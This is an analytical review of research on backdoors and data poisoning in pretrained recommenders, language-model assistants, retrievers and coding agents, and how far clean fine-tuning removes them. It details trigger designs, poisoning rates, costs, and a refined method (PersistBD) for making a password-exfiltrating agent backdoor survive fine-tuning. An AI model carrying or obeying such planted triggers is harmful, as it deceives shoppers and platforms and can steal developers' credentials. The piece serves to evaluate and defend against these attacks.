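The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may have contributed. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the rate they used for pretraining. With small steps and few examples, the weights stay close to the provider's. All the AliEC group figures, not only HIT@5, are nearly identical before and after, which suggests that fine-tuning hardly changed the model. The paper doesn't report how many passes the run made or whether it improved accuracy, so it is unclear whether the run would have been useful to a platform. The learning rate itself is also in doubt, because the fine-tuning command they published for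 the all-user attack on AliEC sets a rate ten times the one in the paper.

Neither explanation accounts for the differences within a dataset, where the data and the stated learning rate were the same. The group preference was much more fragile than the all-user one on CIKM, but less fragile on AliEC. It may have been fragile on CIKM because the provider's own data contradicted it. Women's histories kept their true next items, so pretraining pushed the target items up for men and down for women. The same should have happened on AliEC, but perhaps the group run there stopped earlier. Chance may also have played a part, because the paper's significance tests compare the attacks with the baselines, and it doesn't report how much fine-tuning results vary between runs.

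A fairly inexpensive test would be to fine-tune the CIKM group model on a random 30,000 of the platform's 200,000 clicks and record accuracy along with exposure. If the preference survived, the amount of data would be the likely reason it vanished before. If it still vanished, the reason would have to be the group attack or the dataset. Until someone runs this test, a supplier could overstate the protection fine-tuning offers by quoting only the 96%, and a critic could understate it by quoting only the AliEC figure.

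### When the platform trains only prompts

The attack built for prompt-tuning kept much of its effect after the platform trained its own prompts. HIT@5 in the target group was then 0.725 on CIKM and 0.597 on AliEC, or an average of about 2.2 and 1.8 target items in each top five. With prompts supplied by the provider, the averages were 4.3 and 4.9. The platform's own training therefore removed half of the effect on CIKM and nearly two thirds on AliEC, although the platform was only trying to improve its recommendations.

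Full fine-tuning may well be safer than prompt-tuning, but Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this. The men on CIKM received 0.1 target items after full fine-tuning and 2.2 after prompt-tuning. However, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the simpler attack and prompt-tuned the model with the attack designed for prompts. They report no result for the opposite pairings, so the difference could come from the attack, the adaptation method or both. Platforms would benefit from a test of full fine-tuning on the model with the stronger attack, the one designed for prompts.

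### Does good accuracy hide it?

Wu and colleagues argue that a platform is unlikely to suspect the attacked model because it works so well. They report that it is six to eight times as accurate as a model trained only on the platform's own data. The paper has no table of these results, so readers can't check which measures or datasets they refer to.

The comparison is also too easy, because a model trained on 30,000 clicks over 109,000 products will be poor, and almost any pretrained model should beat it. A platform choosing between pretrained models needs to know how the attacked one compares with a clean one, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. Wu and colleagues accept that attacks generally reduce accuracy but didn't focus on this.

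The exposure figures give some idea of how much accuracy the attack sacrifices. In the attack on all CIKM users, about two of the five places go to products that the provider chose at random, which leaves three for everything else. The loss in accuracy may be smaller than this suggests, because the target items tend to appear low in the list. The ratio of NDCG@5 to HIT@5 is 0.52, and it would be 0.59 if they were spread evenly over the five places. A platform that had only this model might accept its accuracy as normal, and even if it tested a clean competitor and saw a gap, it would still have to work out the reason.

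Overall accuracy is even less informative for a group attack. When the AliEC platform used the provider's prompts, people aged 20 to 30 saw an average of 4.9 target items in their top five recommendations. Accuracy for that group must have been very low unless they wanted those items, yet the average over all users could look fine if the group was small. The paper's measure of "invisibility" doesn't capture this because it is the ratio of exposure inside the target group to exposure outside it, which measures how precisely the attack is aimed rather than how hard it is to notice.

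A platform can also look for tampering without a clean model, by checking whether the model recommends some products far more often than customers click on them. The 300 products were picked at random from 130,000, so they should receive roughly 0.23% of clicks, but they take 27% of the top-five places in the fine-tuned CIKM model. Such a gap doesn't prove tampering, but it gives the platform a short list of products to investigate. Wu and colleagues built a detector on a related idea, and it also found the all-user attack more easily than the group attacks.

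### Is it a backdoor if nothing triggers it?

Wu and colleagues call all their attacks backdoors, but the usual definition is stricter. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which studies recommenders trained from scratch, requires the model to recommend normally whenever the trigger is absent. The attack on all users can't meet this condition, because there are no untargeted users who could get normal recommendations.

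The all-user attack is a planted bias, though there is some case for calling it a backdoor. The provider hides the preference in the weights on purpose, and the platform inherits it unknowingly. A user history that points to a category containing a target item could arguably count as the trigger. But any recommender matches items to a user's history, for example by showing camping products to campers. And with two target items in the average top five, the condition holds for most users most of the time, so it hardly works as a condition.

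The group attacks lie in between. Group membership acts as a partial trigger, because it strengthens an effect that also reaches users outside the group. Under the simpler attack on CIKM, users outside the target group saw the target items about 117 times as often as with the clean model. Under the version aimed at prompts, after the platform had trained its own prompts, their exposure was still about 32 times the clean level on CIKM and 8 times on AliEC. Wu and colleagues also describe prompt-tuning as the trigger for the prompt attack. That would fit the strict definition if the model behaved normally without prompts, but they don't report how it behaves without them.

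Whether a planted preference is called a bias or a backdoor matters because the two need different tests. A platform can observe a bias with ordinary user histories, without guessing a secret trigger. But it can't switch the bias off, so a provider can always reply that the model has simply learned what people like. A true trigger is hard to find, but once somebody has found it, they can run the same history with and without it, and the difference is hard to explain away.

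Whether a preference applies to everyone or needs a trigger also affects how far the fine-tuning results carry over. A preference that applies to everyone affects the model's predictions for every history the platform trains on, so ordinary clicks keep contradicting it. If the platform's data never contain the trigger, clean training has no such examples to correct the model. The falls of 19% and 30% may therefore overstate how much fine-tuning would weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger.

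Models of user behaviour can have a proper trigger. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a click on a popular product. Their recommender is generative, meaning it writes out the code of the next product piece by piece instead of scoring the whole catalogue. They added fake histories amounting to 1% of the training data. In one version, random products led up to the target item, and in the other, the popular product came immediately before it. They then took histories ending in the popular product and measured how much more often the target item reached the top ten with the poisoned model than with a clean one.

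| Dataset | Increase without the trigger in the poison, in percentage points | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and scientific products | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office products | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| Short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 |

The same amount of poison had a much larger effect when it taught the model one narrow association. In one example, from a version of the attack with half as much poison, a shopper had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and finally a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The target item, a metal hose clamp, was not in the clean model's top 50 but ranked first in the poisoned model's list. For histories that didn't end in a trigger, accuracy stayed about the same on the two product datasets and dropped slightly on the video dataset.

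This suggests that a seller has good reason to prefer a trigger, since a popular product brings plenty of traffic and the attack needs little poison. But it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues built their recommender on an untampered general language model, poisoned the data they used to adapt it, and didn't fine-tune the result on clean data afterwards.

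### What has followed since 2023

No independent team seems to have published a replication of Wu and colleagues' results. The closest related paper, *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (2023), appeared at the same conference. It also describes an attack on the pretraining stage, but by an outsider who adds a small number of fake users and can neither inspect nor query the model. According to the abstract, the target item reached real users thousands of times as often as before, though it may have started near zero. That supports Wu and colleagues' warning that fake users can poison a provider's log.

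The literature on "cross-domain" and "cross-system" attacks mostly studies fake user profiles rather than backdoors in pretrained models. In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), the attacker copies real users' histories from one platform and registers them as new users on another. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023), the attacker pretrains a model on one system's data and uses it to design fake users for a second system, but the victim never adopts that model. Newer work on fake users, such as *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), updates the victim model on a mixture of real and fake histories. None of these designs includes a later stage of clean training, so none can measure persistence.

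Pretrained recommenders have moved away from the kind that Wu and colleagues attacked, which required the provider and platform to share a catalogue. *Pre-trained Recommender Systems* discusses two models, ZESRec and UniSRec, that use universal item embeddings, vectors that carry over from one catalogue to another. A provider can pretrain such a model on some shops, and a platform can adapt it to a shop with different products. A dishonest provider would have to attach the preference to something that also carries over, such as a brand name or a style of description. That might make the attack harder to target, or let one planted preference work in many more shops.

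## What a trigger does in language-model recommenders and search

An attacker has more places to put a trigger, such as product titles, search queries and questions, when a recommender reads text instead of item numbers. Researchers have planted triggers in recommenders that pick from a list of titles, in assistants that suggest brands, and in retrievers, which find relevant pages for a search engine. Most of these experiments poisoned the final training run and measured the effect straight afterwards, so they show how strongly a trigger can work but not whether it would survive a platform's fine-tuning. The exception is a backdoored retriever that a platform would download ready-made, but researchers tested it on Wikipedia questions rather than products.

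### A string in a product title

In their BadRec attack, Ning and colleagues inserted a trigger string into the titles of a few products and added fake users who chose those products. Each fake user's history was either random or copied from a real user, so the trigger was the only reliable clue to the choice. A model trained on these examples learns to pick whichever title contains the trigger, regardless of the product or user.

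In one example, a viewer has watched *Titanic*, *Roman Holiday* and *Gone with the Wind*, and the model picks *Waterloo Bridge* from a list of candidates as the next film. Adding the trigger to the title of *Braveheart* makes the model pick *Braveheart* instead.

Most of the results are for LLaRA, a recommender that gives a language model each item's title along with a vector from a conventional recommender. Fake users supplied 1% of the training examples. Ning and colleagues tried three triggers (a character code, the word "Ethereal" and a short poetic sentence) in two positions, at the end of the title and at a random place in it. This made six poisoned models for each of three datasets.

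| Dataset | Test cases | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy of the six poisoned models | Clean model picks the item with the trigger | Poisoned models pick it (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 122 | 47.5% | 46.7–52.1% | 0.8–7.4% | 98.4–100% |
| ML1M (films) | 95 | 41.1% | 43.2–47.4% | 0–1.1% | 95.7–100% |
| Steam (games) | 1,186 | 40.5% | 42.9–47.4% | 1.2–3.0% | 99.4–99.7% |

The added words had almost no effect on the clean model, which was trained without the poison. This rules out the simpler explanation that they just make a title more appealing. The kind of trigger made little difference. "Ethereal" worked about as well as a character code, and a person reviewing product listings would be much less likely to question it.

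The numbers of test cases are inferred from the decimals. For instance, an accuracy of 0.4754 on LastFM fits 58 correct answers out of 122. With so few cases on LastFM and ML1M, one user changes a result by about a percentage point. This hardly weakens the attack figures, since a true success rate below 96% would be very unlikely to produce 95 successes in 95 attempts. But an accuracy loss of several points could go undetected on these two datasets.

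The percentages also appear to leave out replies that named nothing on the list. The lowest ASR, 95.7%, fits 89 of 93 valid replies, whereas 89 of all 95 replies would be 93.7%.

Ning and colleagues conclude that accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but 17 of the 18 poisoned models scored higher than the clean model for the same dataset. A platform choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the poisoned model in those 17 cases. On Steam, the largest gain was seven points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test users. Even so, the poison probably didn't improve accuracy, because each dataset had only one clean model, which may have come out a little worse than average.

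A trigger would also have less effect in a shop than an ASR near 100% suggests, because the test always put it on a product that was already among the candidates. A large shop can't fit its catalogue into a prompt, so an earlier stage has to pick a shortlist. If the lantern reaches the shortlist for 5% of shoppers, even a trigger that always works can't get it shown to more than 5%. To reach more shoppers, a seller would have to get the lantern onto more shortlists by other means or attack the model that picks them.

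Ning and colleagues also attacked TALLRec, which predicts whether a user will like a single title. The attack succeeds when the trigger changes the answer from "no" to "yes". They report that this attack succeeded too. They trained TALLRec on 16 examples and poisoned one, the fewest possible. That is about 6% of the training data, so the often-quoted 1% poisoning rate applies only to LLaRA.

In both cases, the poison was in the data the platform would use to fine-tune a clean language model. BadRec is therefore good evidence that a title trigger can control a text-based recommender, and that a platform should check its own fine-tuning data or, as Ning and colleagues propose, filter product titles. It does not show whether a backdoor already in a pretrained model would survive fine-tuning. These figures come from the April 2025 preprint, and a journal version appeared in 2026.

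### A popular product as the trigger

Zhang and colleagues had less success with a recommender that generates the code of the next product instead of choosing from a shortlist. A target item therefore has to compete with the whole catalogue. As before, the trigger is a click on a popular product, and the poison enters during the platform's own training. Their attacker can't change a title or see inside the model, but can register fake users and request recommendations like any customer.

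The targets came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and the triggers from its 20 most popular products. In the simpler attack described earlier, the fake users clicked random products before the trigger. The full attack, AlignPoison, selects those earlier clicks, favouring products that the recommender already shows often and already connects with the trigger, so the fake histories resemble those of real shoppers. The table gives the percentage-point increase, over a clean model, in the share of triggered histories for which the target item reached the top ten.

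| Dataset | Random earlier clicks, 0.5% poison | Chosen earlier clicks, 0.5% poison | Chosen earlier clicks, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and scientific products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

The hose clamp that jumped to first place shows what the attack can do at its best. Over all triggered histories in that dataset, again with 0.5% poison, the share with the target item in the top three rose by 28.8 percentage points, and the share with it in the top 50 rose by 40.7. A clean model presumably almost never recommends such obscure products, so the target item would still be missing from the top 50 in nearly 60% of triggered histories, and a typical shopper would have seen nothing unusual.

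On the two product datasets, choosing the earlier clicks helped the attack most when there was less poison. For office products, the advantage over random clicks was 6.5 points at 0.5% poison but only 0.4 points at 1%. On the video dataset, the advantage grew slightly, from 11.9 to 13.2 points, because the attack with random clicks became weaker. More poison therefore didn't always help, and doubling it roughly halved the effect of some of the cruder attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. Given this variation, differences of a few points between attacks don't mean much.

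In a smaller test on the video dataset, the rise in the top ten fell only from 23.2 to 20.1 points when several target items shared a trigger. Sharing seems to make the trigger less effective for each seller, but not enough to stop an insider from selling it to several of them.

A platform would also have trouble finding the fake users. Zhang and colleagues ran an established detector of fraudulent accounts and set it to flag 1% of genuine users. It caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, about what flagging accounts at random would catch. Limiting customers' requests for recommendations wouldn't help much either, since an attacker with 100 requests did nearly as well as one with no limit.

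The drop in accuracy on the video dataset would have been a weak sign of the backdoor at best. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the share of ordinary users whose true next item was in the top ten fell from 6% to 4%, a loss of a third of all hits. But the share was 5% at a poisoning rate of 1%, so part of the drop may be chance.

### Assistants that name one brand

A conversational assistant doesn't produce a ranked list, so researchers count how often it mentions the target brand. In 2023, Shu and colleagues used AutoPoison to automate the writing of poisoned instructions, which can steer such models when included in their training data. Yan and colleagues then showed that an attack they called virtual prompt injection could use a small amount of poisoned training data to change a model's answers on chosen topics without changing its other answers.

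In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this to recommendations. They had a language model write the poisoned examples, in which a question containing "fast food" gets an answer that mentions McDonald's. They mixed 10 to 200 of these with 1,000 ordinary examples, fine-tuned several models on the mixture and tested them on 50 new questions. The table gives the percentage of triggered questions whose answers mentioned McDonald's.

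| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.8 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 | – | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 99.9 |

Li and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 20% because they divide the 200 poisoned examples by the 1,000 clean ones, but the poisoned examples make up 17% of the mixture. A platform with far more data could still be vulnerable to a much lower percentage, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

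The comparison has no row for an unpoisoned model, so nobody can tell how much of Qwen's 30.8%, say, comes from the backdoor. McDonald's is the best-known fast-food chain in the world, and an unpoisoned assistant will often mention it when someone asks about fast food. The increase from 10 to 200 poisoned examples is more informative. It is 36 points for LLaMA, 48 for Mistral and 64 for Qwen. If the first ten examples didn't make the model mention McDonald's less often than before, the extra poison caused all of that increase.

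A companion experiment largely avoids the problem. Li and colleagues trained the same models to answer questions about AI companies by claiming that McDonald's is a famous AI company. A clean model would hardly ever make this claim. With ten poisoned examples, LLaMA made it in 25% of triggered answers, Mistral in 61% and Qwen in 13%. With 200 examples, the figures were 98%, 100% and 63%. Ten examples can therefore be enough to plant a brand in a model's answers, though how often it appears depends heavily on the model.

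The brand results are also less precise than they look. The exact figure for GPT-4o, 99.85%, must come from repeated runs or another way of counting, because a single pass over 50 questions can only give multiples of 2%. Any meaningful mention counts as a success, so an answer that lists five chains with McDonald's last scores the same as one that recommends only McDonald's.

It is also unclear how narrow the trigger is. Li and colleagues checked normal performance with general questions from MT-Bench, a standard test for chat models, and the scores barely fell. But those questions wouldn't show whether the model also promoted McDonald's when someone asked about burgers or a quick lunch. If it did, the attack would be closer to a planted bias, like Wu and colleagues' attack on all users, than to a backdoor. A platform could test for this by asking about the same products in different words.

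The attack was almost as strong with a natural phrase as the trigger as it was with an artificial one. With 200 examples, artificial triggers at the start of the question reached 94.7% to 100% on the three open models, while "fast food" reached 94.2% to 96.3%. With 100 examples, the gap was wider on LLaMA, at 98.3% for artificial triggers and 89.0% for "fast food".

Here too, the poison came in during fine-tuning, and the table shows the models immediately afterwards. A platform might end up with such a model by buying poisoned examples from a contractor and training on them itself, or by downloading a model that somebody else had already fine-tuned for recommendations. Using a closed model doesn't remove the first risk. Li and colleagues attacked the two GPT models by uploading their data to the provider's official fine-tuning service, which trained on it. For an open model, the whole procedure,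 including writing 100 examples, took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing.

### How a trigger raises a page's score

Language-model recommenders and search systems usually depend on a retriever to select their input. A dense retriever scores each page or product description against the query, typically by the inner product of their vectors, and returns the highest-scoring ones. A platform that downloads a retriever uses it to encode its own catalogue, so any hidden bias in the retriever affects which products reach the shortlist.

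Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about tents, and the second is close to zero for normal text. A shopper's query about tents is $q = (1, 0)$. A buying guide for tents is at $(0.9, 0)$ and scores 0.9, while the page for the lantern is at $d = (0.3, 0)$ and scores only 0.3. Now suppose that someone has trained the retriever so that a certain trigger adds $t = (0, 1)$ to the vector of any text containing it. If both the query and the lantern page contain the trigger, their score is

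$$(q + t) \cdot (d + t) = q \cdot d + q \cdot t + d \cdot t + t \cdot t$$

The first term is the old score of 0.3. The two middle terms are zero because the trigger uses only the number that is zero for normal text. The last term is 1, whatever the query and the page are about.

| | Tent guide | Lantern page, plain | Lantern page with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query without trigger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
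| Query with trigger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The lantern moves above the guide only when both the query and the product page contain the trigger. A tester who tried only unusual queries, or only unusual product pages, would see no change in the scores. The trigger must also affect some pages' scores more than others, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged.

A real encoder doesn't add a fixed vector for each word, but training can make it behave similarly enough to change the ranking. The attacker also doesn't have to add a trigger to the page. If the retriever places a particular page at $(0.1, 1.2)$, the page scores 0.1 for the plain query and 1.3 for the query with the trigger. The page's own text then serves as the second trigger, and the page's owner may not know this.

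### A retriever that always finds one page

The earliest retriever backdoors cited in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) date from 2024. Clop and Teglia made queries about a chosen topic retrieve one document that contained a prompt injection. In TrojanRAG, Cheng and colleagues linked triggers to malicious texts. Long and colleagues later used grammatical mistakes, which people make unintentionally, as triggers to retrieve passages the attacker had inserted.

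Xu and colleagues regard the need to insert a passage as a serious obstacle, because the owner of a curated collection won't let strangers add to it. This isn't an obstacle on a marketplace, where any seller can write a product page. In their own attack, the attacker supplies a retriever that already prefers one document the attacker knows will be in the collection, so there is no need to insert anything. Of the experiments in this section, only theirs is designed around a platform that adopts a backdoored model.

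They attacked two public retrievers, E5 and Contriever, by training them on 27,500 clean examples and 2,750 poisoned ones. The trigger was the word "author" in the question, and the target was an existing Wikipedia article about Pavia Cathedral. They then gave each retriever to a clean AI agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times per question. The table covers 1,000 questions from each of two collections, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The answer score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

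| Questions and retriever | Cathedral in top three, original retriever | Same, backdoored, no trigger added | Same, backdoored, with trigger | Answer score, backdoored, no trigger added | Answer score, backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 0% | 2.7% | 99.9% | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 0% | 2.2% | 100% | 71.2 | 48.7 |
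| TriviaQA, Contriever | 0% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 71.5 | 46.3 |

This result is stronger than BadRec's because the article had to outrank the rest of the collection, not just a short list of candidates. The effect also lasted through the conversation because, although the agent rewrote its query after each search, the system sends the user's original question, including the trigger, with every new query. The article ranked first in more than 99.7% of all searches after a triggered question. A shopping assistant built the same way would keep finding the same product after a shopper typed the trigger word once.

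The backdoored retriever also returned the cathedral article for about 2% of questions to which nobody had added the trigger. The original retriever never returned it, so a false trigger rate that high would be enough to make a planted preference noticeable. But the trigger, "author", is a common word, and some of those questions, or the agent's own queries, may have contained it anyway.

The drop in the answer score makes the attack less attractive to a seller. One irrelevant article among three results shouldn't halve the score if the other two are as good as before, so the trigger probably pushed out useful pages as well. The agent also needed about one more search per question. A seller wants customers to see the lantern and otherwise find the shop as helpful as ever, but this retriever would make the assistant noticeably worse whenever someone used the trigger word. Xu and colleagues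 didn't try to avoid that. They also measured only what the agent read, so their results don't show whether it would have recommended the cathedral.

In these tests, the researchers added "author" to questions themselves. In a separate test, they used 90 questions that already contained the word, such as ones asking who the author of a book is, to check whether normal use would set off a backdoor. This test used another version of the attack, which hides useful pages instead of promoting a particular one. The answer score fell by 31 to 35 points on HotpotQA and by 14 to 16 on TriviaQA compared with the original retrievers. The promoting version would probably respond to the natural word too, but this test didn't cover it.

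How often ordinary searches would set off a trigger depends on the word. "Author" occurs in 0.8% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and 3% of those in MuSiQue. At those rates, a shop with 100,000 searches a month would have between 800 and 3,000 that contain the trigger. A platform that tests a retriever on 1,000 real queries would probably set off such a trigger several times. It would notice only if somebody looked at the individual results, because a handful of bad ones barely changes the average.

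Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored E5 retriever, again the version that hides useful pages, on 27,500 clean pairs of questions and documents for 5 to 30 passes through the data. At the best point in that range, the answer score for triggered questions went from 25.6 to 25.5 on HotpotQA and from 46.7 to 47.5 on TriviaQA. The training didn't repair the damage, even though each pass included about 220 pairs that matched the trigger with the correct document, assuming "author" is about as common in the training pairs as in TriviaQA.

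This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that a text trigger can outlast fine-tuning, but the test was easy for the backdoor to survive. The clean fine-tuning pairs came from the official training data for the same kind of search, and the attackers had apparently already trained the model on the same number of pairs from that source. The model may therefore have had little left to learn, so fine-tuning may have barely changed its weights. A shop's own queries and product pages would differ much more from the data the attackers used.

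## Judging how much ordinary fine-tuning removes

Clean fine-tuning removed almost all of one preference that Wu and colleagues planted, left another untouched, and did little to remove the one in Xu and colleagues' retriever. A platform should expect fine-tuning to make a backdoor much weaker but not remove it, unless the attacker designed it to last. In the most careful test so far, clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, although in an earlier version of the same test the rate stayed as high as 49%.

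That test used coding agents. Nobody appears to have planted a text trigger in a pretrained product recommender, fine-tuned it on clean data and measured how much of the backdoor remained. The estimate therefore has to rely on tests of models built for other tasks and on an understanding of why fine-tuning weakens backdoors.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far.

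A platform's training lowers the clean loss, which measures mistakes on the platform's own data. A backdoored model also has a backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The platform can't measure this loss without knowing the trigger, but both losses depend on the same weights, so a step that lowers one usually changes the other. If $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $G_{bd}$ that of the backdoor loss, the step moves the weights by $-\eta G_{cl}$, and the backdoor loss changes by about

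$$\Delta L_{bd} \approx -\eta \, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to explain why some backdoors outlast others. It works for a small step but becomes less reliable over many steps, because both gradients change with the weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the backdoor depends on the second, so that $G_{bd} = (0, 2)$. The learning rate is 0.1. The backdoor loss starts at 0.3, which means that the model gives the attacker's output with probability $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%. The result of one clean step depends on the clean gradient:

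| Clean gradient | Dot product | Backdoor loss afterwards | Probability of the attacker's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | −2 | 0.5 | 61% | Erosion |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.3 | 74% | No change |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0.1 | 90% | Reinforcement |

With (3, −1), training on the clean data raises the second weight, which happens to damage the backdoor. With (3, 0), it leaves that weight unchanged. With (3, 1), it lowers the weight, and the backdoor gets stronger although no training example is poisoned. The platform couldn't tell these cases apart by watching its own training because, by the same approximation, its clean loss would fall by 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0.

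A rare trigger often ends up close to the middle case. Language models look up a vector for each piece of text, and if a piece of the trigger never occurs in the platform's data, no clean example uses that piece's vector. The clean gradient for the vector is then zero, or nearly zero in models that use the same vectors to choose their output, so whatever part of the backdoor is stored in it stays there. Something similar may have protected Wu and colleagues' target items on AliEC, where training probably never updated many of the product vectors. A common trigger such as "waterproof" is less protected, because the platform's data will contain searches for waterproof jackets that led to purchases of other brands.

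This argument about where gradients can reach covers only part of the model. Clean training changes the layers that all inputs share, and the trigger's vector passes through those layers too. Clean training also makes normal outputs more likely, and these compete with the attacker's output. Each effect may be tiny in a single step and still add up over thousands of steps.

The dot product is also close to zero when the clean gradient is small, which happens once a model has learned what it can from the clean data. This may be why Xu and colleagues' retriever kept its backdoor, since it had probably been trained on very similar data before.

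### Coding agents after 3,000 clean updates

Zhan and colleagues tested the scenario that worries an adopter, in which one party plants a backdoor and another fine-tunes the model on clean data. They measured the backdoor before and after that fine-tuning. Their models were agents that repair software by reading files and issuing commands. When a file contained a particular comment, the backdoored agent issued a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. To plant the backdoor, the researchers trained each model on 2,345 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair were identical except that one had the trigger and the malicious command.

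The researchers then simulated a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful repairs, or nearly five passes through the data. None of those records came from the tasks used to plant or test the backdoor. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward. The table gives the ASR on 100 triggered inputs. The last two columns are for a version of the backdoor that the researchers refined before release so that it would last.

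| Model size (parameters) | As released | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Refined version, after fine-tuning | Refined version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed between 80% and 93% of the plain backdoor, and the share removed did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The remaining backdoor was still selective, since the agents never issued the malicious command on 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

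Whether a remaining 7% is serious depends on the attacker's aim. It is alarming in a coding agent, because one successful theft of a company's passwords may be enough. A seller who wants customers to see a lantern earns in proportion to how often the trigger works. If the extra exposure in the invented shop fell to a fifth, the string would bring 16,000 additional views a month instead of 80,000. Its value to the seller would drop from $4,000 to $800, which might still justify the effort of editing a title.

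The 7% to 20% range is less certain than it looks. In the earlier version of the experiment, some of the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and fine-tuning the model overlapped, and the plain backdoor kept 40% of its success on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion one. The planting and fine-tuning data shared only two complete records, though they may have shared more of the underlying tasks. Whatever the cause, a moderate change in the data changed survival in the smaller model from 49% to 8%. A platform's data will differ from both versions much more than they differ from each other.

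Training for longer on the same records helped very little. Another 3,100 updates on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the ASR from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. When the researchers instead trained the 17% model on 4,871 records it had never seen, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The gradient formula could explain the difference, because a model gets only small corrections from data it has already fitted. But the new records were of failed repairs, whereas the old ones were of successful repairs, and the run on new records was about four times as long as the 800-update run it was compared with. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent still worked well afterwards. New data therefore look more promising than more passes over the old data, but this comparison doesn't prove that they work better.

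Reinforcement learning preserved whatever fine-tuning had left of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues add that it sometimes increased the ASR, but the evidence for that is mixed. When they placed the trigger at the earliest possible point, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six cases in 100 that could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version of the experiment is less likely to be chance. The researchers leave the cause open. The backdoor may have survived this stage partly because reinforcement learning made a twentieth as many updates as fine-tuning, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate, so it had much less opportunity to change the model.

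Anyone who compared the largest backdoored model with the original would have rejected it, even without suspecting a backdoor. It solved 20 of 300 standard repair tasks, down from 101 before the attack, and the developer's fine-tuning didn't repair the damage. The same comparison wouldn't raise suspicion about the two smaller models, which solved none of the tasks even before the attack. Ning and colleagues' title trigger didn't visibly reduce the recommender's accuracy, and it remains unknown whether a backdoor that does so little visible damage survives fine-tuning better or worse.

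### Why two backdoors with the same success rate can differ

All three plain backdoors had a 100% attack success rate (ASR) at release, so ASR could not be used to predict how well each would last. Zhan and colleagues found two properties that could. One, which they call strength, is high when the backdoor loss is low. It can keep rising after the ASR reaches 100%, because a model can become more certain of an output it already gives every time. With a stronger backdoor, the model can lose more certainty before its behaviour changes.

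The other property, gradient compatibility, is the dot product from the formula divided by the length of the backdoor gradient:

$$C = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert}$$

For the two-weight model it is −1, 0 and 1 in the three cases. For the plain backdoors it was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, from the smallest model to the largest. All three values are negative, so these backdoors started in the erosion case, even though ordinary code is very unlikely to contain the trigger. A rare trigger is evidently not enough to protect a backdoor.

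To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each at least twice. Among variants with a compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Starting with a compatibility close to zero therefore doesn't guarantee survival. The gradients change during fine-tuning, and a weak backdoor has little margin. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better, with some exceptions. The variants came from the overlapping data, and the researchers could hold each property only roughly constant while changing the other.

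The refined backdoor, PersistBD, improves both properties. After planting the ordinary backdoor, the attacker trains the model further to strengthen the association and align it with the changes that clean fine-tuning will probably make. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor loss fell to about a thirtieth of its previous value and the compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016. The attacker used examples of similar work from other tasks and never saw the developer's data. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 74%, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor, while the two versions solved similar numbers of repair tasks, 23 and 20 out of 300.

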